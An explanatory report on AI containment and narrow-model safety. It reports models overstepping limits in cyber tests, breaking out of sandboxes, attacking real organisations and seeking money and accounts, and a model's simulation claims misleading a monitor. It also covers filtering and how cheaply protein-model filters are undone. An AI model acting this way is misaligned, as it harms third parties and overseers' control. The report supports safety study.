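Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection while the tests were running. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed the intrusions when Anthropic contacted them. Anthropic began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its incident, and by the next day had found three cases among 141,006 test runs. But the search had missed some transcripts, and the Opus 4.6 case, from January, was not discovered until August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

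The three cases first disclosed involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those reviewed. Someone reading a random 1% of the transcripts would have had only about a 6% chance of seeing any of the six. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, after the fact, and had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

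Dividing AI into isolated tools means that each tool needs its own correct settings. If a company runs 50 tools and each has an independent 1% chance of a wrong setting, the chance that at least one is exposed is about 40% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). A wrong setting on one tool exposes less than a wrong setting on a general system would, but someone has to check all 50. The mistakes may also not be independent. Three competing developers had similar failures because they used the same tester.

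Isolation can also fail when the settings are right. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) contrasts the configuration errors at Meta and Anthropic with the OpenAI case, in which an agent used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet. The models then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Some observers saw this as a "warning shot", according to ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026). A sandbox's security therefore depends partly on how good the system inside it is at finding flaws.

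### A classifier behind the same connection

If the machine with the faulty connection had held a single-purpose classifier that could only label files by whether they look malicious, the classifier could not have attacked anyone. An outsider might still have used the connection to copy the files or tamper with the classifier.

The classifier is safe here because it cannot act, not because its knowledge is narrow. A general language model that could only answer "malicious" or "harmless" could not have used the connection either. A specialised hacking agent could have used it, and most of the intrusions took little skill. Anthropic mentions weak passwords and services that required no login.

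Broad ability did matter in the Mythos 5 case. The model reached the internet with login details it had found during the exercise, then spent most of the session trying to open an account with the software library. It tried many email providers, looked for a phone number and briefly tried to get money to pay for one. A model that could only exploit software might well have failed to register.

Having a single purpose did not help, since each model kept trying to solve its one exercise. Mythos 5 looked for money in order to find one flag, which counts against Drexler's argument that bounded tasks give a system no reason to acquire resources. But Drexler also wanted limits on scope and time and a penalty for side effects. These exercises set no limits on where to search, and the runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

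### What made the models stop

To see what influenced the models, Anthropic restarted them from chosen points in the transcripts, sometimes after editing the evidence they could see. It calls this *resampling*.

In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence separately, they judged 79% of it to be from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged signs that the systems were real in only about 1% of its actions. At the point where it was about to commit to the attack, stronger evidence that the target was real raised the share of replays in which it said this might be the case from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays, the same as before. Telling the model outright that the machine was on the public internet stopped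 the upload by the original route every time, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do it.

Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. It engaged with the company's website in about 69% of replays. A record showing that the business had existed for years made almost no difference to that rate. A notice on the site forbidding access cut it to about 23%, with nearly all of the remaining engagement limited to reading, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero.

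Clear limits might therefore have prevented much of the harm, but they would have needed repeating. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the exercise's scope was the last thing in its input, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

In July, Anthropic found it somewhat reassuring that the research model stopped once it had identified its target as real. Resampling suggests that this was mostly luck, since the model stopped in only about 5.5% of replays from the same point.

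The transcripts also show the limits of transparency. Anthropic could read the models' reasoning, but it initially accepted Mythos 5's statements that it was in a simulation, and so described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures. By September it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what they said they believed. When given the Mythos 5 transcript, one of Anthropic's newer automated monitors also accepted the model's claim that nothing was real and raised no alarm. Other monitors, which are narrow tools designed to block a general system's dangerous actions as they happen, caught these behaviours reliably.

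### How firm isolation is now

Newer Claude models seem less inclined to cross boundaries. In a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going out of bounds, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also replayed the moment when Mythos 5 committed to its attack. Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of replays, Mythos 5.1 in about 85% and Opus 5 in all of them. The one exception to this improvement was that Opus 5 almost never held back at the point where the research model turned to systems near its target.

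A rate of 30% is still high, but its implications for real systems are unclear. In the simulated exercise, the two newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the results to the real world. The replays are also limited because each covered only one step and began from another model's actions.

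Progress has been uneven across developers. *Updates on AISI's work*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned software supply chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Mythos 5 made the same kind of attack, in which the attacker plants something harmful in software that others install.

Models have also become much better at getting past barriers when someone asks them to. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports results on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network. The network took five months to build, and its designers left no deliberate way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in without human help in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra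 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median time as 15.4 hours and its median cost as $168.

The conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The result therefore doesn't show that the public version could break into a well-defended company. The setup error is another example of a test environment that differed from what its designers intended.

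A company that separates its AI tools from one another relies on some of the same controls that protect a network, such as passwords, permissions and limits on which machines can connect, although breaking into a network is different from escaping from a sandbox. If one of those tools is an agent as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, the controls around the other tools offer less protection than they would against a classifier.

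### Setup errors or a problem with generality

Defenders of general systems can reply that these incidents were testing mistakes, which developers can correct without giving up generality. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, a commentary for the security company Sophos, McKerchar regards the OpenAI and Anthropic cases mainly as containment failures that long-established security practice addresses. Kerns likewise attributes the Google case to human error. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

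Anthropic now asks outside testers to check that the environment is isolated before every test, confirm that the exercise has a solution and monitor each run as it happens. Prompts should tell a model not to access the internet instead of telling it that it has no access, since an instruction still applies if the connection turns out to be open.

Evidence also suggests that the behaviour comes partly from flawed training. In a spring 2026 review, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its training environments for faults, including tasks that a model could pass by cheating. It later trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and none of the ordinary models tested the same way misbehaved as badly. If faulty tasks are to blame, removing them should help however general the model is, though Anthropic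 doesn't think they are the only cause.

Setup errors do not explain every case. In August the AI Security Institute disclosed that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so better isolation settings would not have prevented the harm unless the institute had run the test offline.

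The incidents are stronger evidence against giving capable agents open-ended hacking tasks with their safeguards off than against general-purpose AI itself. But they do weaken any argument for general systems that relies on containment alone, because a system that can improvise has more ways to turn one wrong setting into harm. Developers cannot keep every test offline, since some need internet access. For those tests, Anthropic plans to work out with the testers whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its assigned scope.

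## Attempts to build a capable but narrow model

Cutting a model off from the internet leaves its abilities intact, so one wrong setting can expose all of them. A model with only narrow abilities would have less to expose, but it would also have to be good at its job. Most specialised models are fine-tuned general models, and the best AI systems in any particular field are currently general ones, as Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) point out in *On the creation of narrow AI*. They investigated both training a strong narrow model from scratch and cutting down a general one.

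### Learning a hard task through easier ones

Their main experiment uses parity. The parity of a string of 0s and 1s is 1 if it contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. Here is a small example with four groups of four digits:

| Group | Digits | Number of 1s | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1011 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 0110 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 1000 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1110 | 3 | 1 |

A simple task asks for the parity of one group. The composite task asks for the parity of all 16 digits, which is 1 because they contain nine 1s. Anyone who already knows the four group parities can save work by taking the parity of those instead. They are 1, 0, 1 and 1, which contain three 1s, so the answer is again 1.

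The networks had to solve a harder version, in which the 16 relevant digits were unmarked among 64. Four more digits specified which groups to count. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on a mixture of the four simple tasks and the composite task, and 27 learned the composite task. Of 40 networks trained on the composite task alone, none learned it within two billion examples. The successful networks typically needed no more than 200 million examples, a fifth of them composite.

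Neural networks learn through many small adjustments, each of which should slightly reduce the error. In parity tasks, a partly correct solution reduces the error by almost nothing. A network that has found 15 of the 16 relevant digits still does no better than a coin toss, because the missing digit reverses the answer half the time. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 digits from 64, but only about 635,000 ways to choose four. The simple tasks let a network find each group of four digits separately, and it then only has to combine four answers.

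Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first layer of the network computes the group parities and the second combines them. Consistent with this, networks with two hidden layers learned the composite task much faster than networks with one, and somewhat more reliably. But 19 of the 40 networks with one hidden layer also learned it, so the simple tasks seem to help in other ways too.

*Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) reports a related effect in another artificial task, where the order of training mattered as well as the mixture of tasks. Models that trained on all the rules at once never mastered more than four, even when the researchers made them much larger. Models learned more rules when they started with two and were given another each time they did well enough.

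If real skills build on one another like this, a developer can't produce a strong programmer by training a model only on difficult programs. The parity experiment supports including a task's prerequisites but, unlike Stein's paradox, gives no reason to add unrelated tasks. In practice, nobody has a complete list of the simpler skills behind programming or medical diagnosis. Training on a large part of the web is a way to include them without knowing what they are.

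Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and say it is unclear whether real tasks show such strong effects. They point out that self-driving cars do not need to learn from a huge body of text. Their result shows that narrow training can fail badly on a task that a model can learn with broader training, but it does not show how many useful tasks are like that.

### Cutting a general model down

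A developer with a general model could try *pruning* it, which means deleting parts of the network. This would be easy if each skill had its own neurons, the simple units that make up the network.

Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on two separate families of parity tasks, then tried to keep only one. They switched off each neuron in turn, measured the effect on the task they wanted to keep, and deleted the least important neurons first. Accuracy on that task soon fell. A short round of retraining could restore it, but often restored some of the unwanted task as well, which suggests that the two tasks shared neurons. The amount of sharing varied between training runs, and in some networks pruning did remove the unwanted task.

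They got better results by first training the network further on the wanted task with a penalty called *group lasso*, a form of regularisation. If g stands for the group of weights belonging to one neuron, and θᵢ for a single weight, the penalty is

R(θ) = Σ_g √(Σ_{i∈g} θᵢ²).

Training then minimises the usual error plus λR(θ), where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Two weights of 3 and 4 add √(9 + 16) = 5 to R(θ) if they belong to the same neuron, but 3 + 4 = 7 if they belong to different ones. Training therefore tends to use a few neurons and shrink all the weights of the others towards zero. After this training, the researchers could delete more neurons without losing the wanted task, and they could not recover the unwanted task at any level of pruning.

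The researchers also tried pruning on more realistic tasks. They cut down a network that recognises handwritten digits so that it only had to recognise even ones, and cut down Llama 3.2 1B, a small general language model, to predict Python code. In both cases, pruning followed by retraining generally worked better than training a small model from scratch. It also beat *distillation*, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one's outputs. So the most efficient way to get a small Python model was to start from a general one, at least for someone who already had the general model.

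However, Michaud and colleagues did not measure what else these pruned models could do. Their experiments therefore show that pruning can make a model smaller while keeping one skill, but not whether it removes the others. After enough retraining, deleting parts of Llama at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that scored as least important for Python. Random deletion should have done worse if Python had occupied a distinct set of neurons that the scores could identify. The researchers acknowledge that a more sophisticated pruning method might succeed where theirs did not.

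### Cleaner neurons than expected

Such a method would need a good account of what each neuron does. For years, many researchers doubted that such an account was possible. A well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with fewer neurons than concepts to represent uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts.

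Cammarata disputed this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. The paper treats a neuron's positive and negative activity as separate cases. In the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these cases have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how much weak activity is included.

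Other findings support part of this picture. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, an article from Anthropic's fellowship programme, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once to a model's output in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the least active 92.2% of neurons in the specialised parts of another Qwen model each time it processed text, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

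Different neurons are active for different pieces of text, so a developer could not necessarily delete 92% of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied a similar test to 23 open-weight models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed at any one point in a text fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold.

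Clearer neurons could help a developer choose what to prune and check what remains. The developer might find, for example, that a model supposedly limited to Python still has neurons for chemistry. But a neuron with an understandable function can still serve several fields. Shone and Dunlap found one that adds the name "John" when the subject is either John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, or the author of the fourth Gospel. Deleting it to remove hacking knowledge could also damage the model's knowledge of the Bible.

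Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact. Knowledge can therefore be spread across many neurons even when researchers can tell what those neurons represent. Some abilities are less spread out. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that switching off particular attention heads, the components that carry information between words, can remove specific capabilities.

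None of this changes the result about learning. Even if every neuron served exactly one task, a network might still need to train on the simple parity tasks to learn the composite one.

### Leaving one field out

A developer can also leave a single dangerous field out of a general model, instead of trying to keep only one skill. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, or have another model check its answers. Both safeguards leave the knowledge in the weights, where a jailbreak or further training may bring it out. Attempts to delete knowledge after training, known as *unlearning*, have a similar weakness. In a second article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

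Data filtering removes material before the model learns it. Filters usually remove whole documents, which is crude. If an article about growing vegetables indoors mentions food poisoning once, the developer has to discard the whole article or keep the medical sentence. Models can learn from such isolated passages. In 2019, researchers found that GPT-2 had learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages.

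Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual *tokens* instead, the words or parts of words that a language model processes. Their models were too small to show truly dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to remove it while keeping nearby subjects such as biology. They worked as follows:

1. They used an existing tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, and another model sorted the descriptions of those features. About 600 concerned medicine.
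2. They marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the mark to neighbouring tokens that activated any of them. This let them capture phrases such as "insert the catheter" as well as single keywords.
3. They trained a small, cheap classifier on these examples and used it to label all the training text. It reads the text on both sides of a token, since "virus" may refer to medicine or to computer security.
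4. They trained language models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on the filtered text. In one version, the model could read the medical tokens but did not learn to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaced them.

Rathi and Radford measured the effect of filtering by estimating how much computation an ordinary model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. To match the largest model trained with medical tokens blanked out, an ordinary model needed about a seven-thousandth of the computation, which they call a 7,000-fold slowdown. Filtering whole documents gave a slowdown of about 30-fold.

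These figures make the loss of knowledge sound more extreme than it is, because a model's performance improves slowly as computation increases. When model size and training text grow in proportion, as they did here, computation rises with the square of model size. By this calculation, the filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model with 20 million parameters, while filtering documents left it at the level of one with about 330 million.

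The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. A separate model graded their written answers and marked the token-filtered models correct at most a tenth as often as an unfiltered model. One answer described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores but had no noticeable effect on other subjects, including other sciences. The token-filtered models did worse than the document-filtered model on two of the three tests of medical knowledge and equally well on the subjects they were meant to keep.

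After filtering, the developers could still control how the model responded to medical questions. Given the same refusal training, models with medical tokens blanked out refused medical questions about twice as often as unfiltered models did, and they refused few ordinary requests. Document-filtered models refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suspect that a filtered model can learn to refuse whatever looks unfamiliar. That would explain why the filtered models had more trouble telling neurology from infectious disease than telling medicine from other subjects.

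The main weakness of filtering is the labelling. Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their reference labels about 11% of the time, and small increases in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more text, but the model then loses more of what it should keep. Rathi and Radford call filtering a "blunt instrument" because it removes text about a subject, which may not be the text that contributes most to a dangerous ability.

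### Confining a field to removable parts

Labelling errors can make a filter discard a lot of harmless data. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier filter for hazardous biology that caught 98% of its target, but more than half of what it removed was harmless, and developers would have lost over 8% of their training data. The paper's own method lets the model learn the unwanted field but tries to confine that knowledge to parameters that developers can later erase.

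The developers reserve a small part of the network for biology. In one experiment, this was 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each block and one of the 32 attention heads. When the model trains on text labelled as biology, only the reserved parameters change. When it trains on text labelled as something else, the reserved parameters are turned off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Text with an uncertain label trains the whole network as usual. After training, the developers set the reserved parameters to zero.

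Training unwanted knowledge into reserved parameters and then erasing them tolerates labelling mistakes better than filtering does, because once those parameters have begun to specialise, text with a missing label still mostly changes them. Shilov and colleagues showed this by trying to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they erased the reserved parameters, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. This leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

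In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Their method removed more knowledge of biology than filtering out biology articles did, even when the filter also excluded medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The model also kept more knowledge of those related subjects than it did under the stricter filter. The method needed about 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same level of general knowledge. The researchers call their results a proof of concept because they measured only how well small models predicted text.

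The separation has to begin before the model learns hazardous material. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applied the same rule to a model that had already learned some. After the researchers removed the reserved parts, the model still scored 68.4% on a test of hazardous knowledge, because the rule only stops new knowledge from reaching the other parameters. The researchers needed further steps to move the old knowledge out of those parameters.

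Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues extended the idea to several fields at once in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026). They trained an 800-million-parameter model with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. An operator can switch on only the modules a user needs, which applies the principle of least privilege to knowledge instead of data or tools. For example, a vaccine laboratory might get the virology module without the cybersecurity one. Serving five such combinations with data filtering would mean training five models, at about five times the cost.

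Removal is less complete when fields overlap. In an earlier test on children's stories, Roland and colleagues tried to remove a model's ability to predict stories about deadlines. The model still predicted them as well as an ordinary model that had completed 61% of its training, probably because most of the language in them also appears in other stories. Data filtering did no better, with a figure of 65%.

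### "Only this field" and "everything except this field"

There is much stronger evidence that researchers can remove one field of knowledge from a language model than that they can limit a model to one field. Rathi and Radford's models lost most of their medical knowledge but kept their knowledge of other subjects, so they were still general models. None of these studies produced a language model that was strong in one field and demonstrably weak in all the others.

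Michaud and colleagues think the prospects for a capable narrow model depend on what general ability consists of. If a general model is a large collection of separate mechanisms, a developer should be able to copy only the ones a job needs. If its ability comes from a single method applied to everything, a model limited to one field may never match it. The filtering results show that knowledge of a subject can largely be separated, but they provide little evidence about planning or reasoning, which a model can learn from almost any subject.

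Removing a field of knowledge from a model helps mainly against misuse in that field, not against prompt injection or an agent that breaks out of a sandbox. The skills used in such break-outs would be harder to remove. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities closely tied to useful ones, such as attacking and defending computer systems. Bengio and colleagues find that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

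A developer who removes dangerous fields has to identify each one in advance. A model trained for only one field would lack dangerous knowledge outside that field, including knowledge that nobody had thought to list.

Results from small models are encouraging for larger ones. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew to 1.8 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues found the same for both filtering and their modules in models of up to 5 billion parameters, and the losses in the subjects they kept stayed small. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) used a related method on models with up to 32 billion parameters, but to remove unwanted behaviour added to a finished model rather than knowledge learned from the start.

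The trend could still reverse. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a trigger at every model size they tried. This makes the worry more plausible, although planting a trigger is much easier than teaching a field. Researchers also don't know whether a large model could work out the missing knowledge from harmless text. *DETER* (2026), which adds training against medical knowledge on top of filtering, cautions that its results in models of up to about a billion parameters may not extend to hazardous abilities or larger models.

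Access to outside information can also broaden a model that was made narrow by limiting what it knows. Shilov and colleagues expect their method, like filtering, to fail if someone puts the missing information in the prompt, and an agent with a search tool might find that information on its own. Anyone who has the weights can also try to train the knowledge back in. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) measures how much effort this takes for protein models.

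## A narrow model with dangers of its own: protein language models

A protein language model can't write an email, browse the web or break into a computer, so it has few of the weaknesses of a general assistant or agent. But being narrow may not be enough to make it safe. Biosecurity researchers worry that a model that works well on proteins in general may also work well on the proteins of viruses.

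### What the model predicts

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, each standing for one amino acid. A protein language model is trained on a huge collection of known proteins with some of the letters hidden, and it learns to predict them from the letters that remain. Evolution has discarded most versions of a protein that don't work, so a model that predicts the missing letters well has also learned something about which changes a protein can tolerate. Researchers use these models to predict whether a mutation will damage a protein, or which parts of the folded chain touch, and these predictions help them design drugs and enzymes.

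A vaccine developer wants to predict which mutations a virus could survive, because those mutations may appear in future strains. Someone trying to make a virus more dangerous could want the same predictions. The model needs no other ability to be harmful, so restricting it to this one task would not remove the danger.

The danger is still mostly in the future. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) quotes Steph Guerra of RAND, who says AI is advancing very fast in biology but "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". She is more concerned about openly available biological tools and data than about those drug companies keep private.

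### Training without viruses

Some developers leave viral data out of the training set before they publish a model's weights. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, several of them from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested this safeguard in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained models from scratch in five sizes, ranging from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained some models on every kind of protein and others on data with viral proteins filtered out. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, while the widest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives.

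The models followed the design of ESM-2, a widely used family of protein models. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* surveyed 1,196 models and found that, of the 253 built on an existing model, 58 used a version of ESM-2.

Filtering made models of every size worse at filling in viral proteins, and larger models lost more, but performance on other proteins barely changed. The researchers also scored how well the models' rankings of mutations matched laboratory measurements, with 1 meaning a perfect match and 0 meaning no relation. On viral proteins, the largest model scored 0.196 higher than the smallest without filtering, but only 0.071 higher when the training data contained no viral proteins. On other proteins, the difference was about 0.23 either way.

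Most of the measured loss in performance came from one viral family, the retroviruses, which include HIV. In the largest model, they accounted for about 77.5% of the loss in filling in missing parts of viral proteins, counting only families with at least 20 test sequences. They were also the only family for which the researchers could be confident that filtering had worsened the model's predictions about mutations. The unfiltered models performed best on retroviruses, so filtering could reduce performance most there.

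The average result therefore makes the filter look more protective than it was. Most of the loss was on human viruses outside the researchers' list of pathogens of concern. This may be partly because ESM-2 models are relatively poor at viral proteins, which leaves less capability for a filter to remove. A better model might lose more, but it would also be more worrying without the filter.

These tests measure skill at prediction, and nobody has a reliable way to convert the scores into an estimate of the risk of harm. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) examined Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences whose developers had left many viruses out of the training data. The paper found signs that further training could bring back harmful capabilities, but concluded that the model's abilities were still limited and hard to exploit.

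### Undoing the filter for less than $80

Maiwald and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the removed proteins, which restored almost all the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end chip, which would cost $47 to $79 to rent. At the same rate, the chip time would cost about $15 for the 650-million-parameter model and no more than $1.50 for the smaller ones.

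Restoring the knowledge took no more than 1.4 billion tokens of training, less than half a percent of the 315 billion used to train each model originally. This extra training slightly worsened performance on non-viral proteins, but the loss was much smaller than the gain on viral ones.

The cost of undoing the filter rises with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a real obstacle for much larger models. Between 650 million and 3 billion parameters, the cost rose roughly in proportion to size. If that continued, it would reach roughly $1,600 to $2,600 for a model with 100 billion parameters, the largest size that Epoch AI mentions for a biology model. The cost rose faster between the smaller sizes, so the true figure could be several times higher, but many individuals could still afford it.

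The computing needed to undo a filter in a general language model can be just as cheap. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about biological threats out of the training data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The filtered model resisted retraining more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. But Maiwald and colleagues estimate that an attacker with suitable data could reverse the filtering for less than $100.

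That condition matters more for language models than for protein models. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their model on material from an existing research project, which had spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests. They think collecting good data for such an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. Most of the relevant protein data is already public, so $80 is much closer to the full cost of restoring a protein model, not counting the skill required.

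The filtered language model did not regain its missing knowledge when retrained on ordinary encyclopedia text, but the protein model recovered part of its lost ability to predict viral mutations after training on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins. A scientist could therefore unintentionally weaken the safeguard by adapting the protein model for legitimate work.

When the researchers removed only some viral families from the training data, the models mostly got worse at those families and stayed about as good at the others. This was one encouraging result for people who want to restrict data, because the models seem to need data on a particular family to become good at it. Governments can't withdraw sequences that are already public, but limiting access to new and especially sensitive datasets could still slow the development of dangerous models.

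### Downloaded models and hosted ones

Filtering matters so much for protein models because their developers usually have no other control after release. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 3 billion parameters takes up about 6 gigabytes. Once people have downloaded it, the developer can't see what they do with it, refuse a request or take it back. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that specialised biological models are smaller than leading language models because they learn mainly from biological data, and that this makes them easier to train, share and modify.

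Protein models can also be cheap to rebuild. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, estimate that the protein-structure model AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million to train in 2021 and might cost as little as $50,000 today. The public database it was trained on took decades and about $12 billion to build. Withholding one model's weights therefore offers limited protection if others can train a substitute on the same data.

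A company that runs a general model on its own computers has more control, because it can record requests, refuse some of them, close accounts and change its safeguards overnight. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) mentions five cases that Anthropic disclosed, in which people hid their locations and tried to get Claude to help make pathogens or toxins more dangerous. If they had used a downloaded model, its developer would probably never have known about the attempts.

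Epoch AI found documented safeguards in 95% of leading language models but only 1.4% of the other models in its survey. The gap partly reflects differences in risk, since many biology models do nothing that anyone could use as a weapon. About 23% of the surveyed models had open weights, while only 3.8% were available solely through a programming interface, where the provider can control access.

None of this makes general models inherently safer. Developers publish the weights of general models too, and SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that the best-scoring open-weight model refused fewer than half of the dangerous biology questions it was asked, compared with almost all for the strictest model. SecureBio puts open-weight models only about four months behind closed ones in capability. Users can also retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing.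 According to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, fewer than 100 training examples can undo techniques meant to make such models resist tampering.

Providers can also control access to specialised models. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) describes a growing number of companies that offer biological design through websites or programming interfaces without releasing the underlying models. This lets a provider check its customers, but NTI warns that restricted access can make it harder for outsiders to learn what the models can do. The security advantage of a hosted general model thus comes from hosting, and a narrow model could be hosted too, with some loss of transparency.

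### Whether the tool still needs an expert

Defenders of narrow tools can reply that a protein model does nothing by itself. Somebody has to choose the right model, prepare its inputs, interpret its numerical output and then do difficult laboratory work. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, agrees that many advanced biological tools require substantial expertise. But it warns that general agents may supply some of that expertise, and that the combination may create abilities that separate tests of the agent and the tool would miss.

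Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested how well seven general models operate such tools in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, which RAND published in June 2026. Many of the models scored around 80% when asked which tool performs a given function, but they did worse when the question described a realistic research problem. They could run two specialist tools on simple tasks, but most did so inconsistently, often because they mishandled data. Giving the models more biological detail did not reliably help, so even an expert might struggle to predict what a model needs to be told.

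*Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2026) compared general models with 11 human specialists on parts of a protein-design project. The table shows average scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Task | Human specialists | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the project | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Running a design tool | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Choosing the best results | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

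The two models matched or beat the specialists on most of these tasks, but neither could reliably complete the whole project. Gemini 3 Pro was the only model to get a perfect score at least once on each of the eight steps that followed planning. Multiplying its success rates, as Cai and colleagues suggest, gives about a 3% chance of completing all eight perfectly in a row. The researchers supplied the correct answers from earlier steps, so mistakes could not build up as they would in a real project. However, Gemini 3 Pro is no longer among the strongest models, and newer ones are much better at long tasks.

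Seven of the 15 models, all hosted ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, refused every task. The four open-weight models did worse than the best hosted models on most tasks. Refusals by hosted models therefore offer some protection for now, but that protection will weaken if open-weight models keep catching up.

General models may also help people alter specialist tools. Righetti and colleagues describe an experiment in which an AI engineer with no biology background used a general coding agent to partly undo Evo 2's data filtering in one weekend, for about $760. They consider the present risk low because other public models already outperform the altered one, and they acknowledge that someone without the engineer's skills might have failed.

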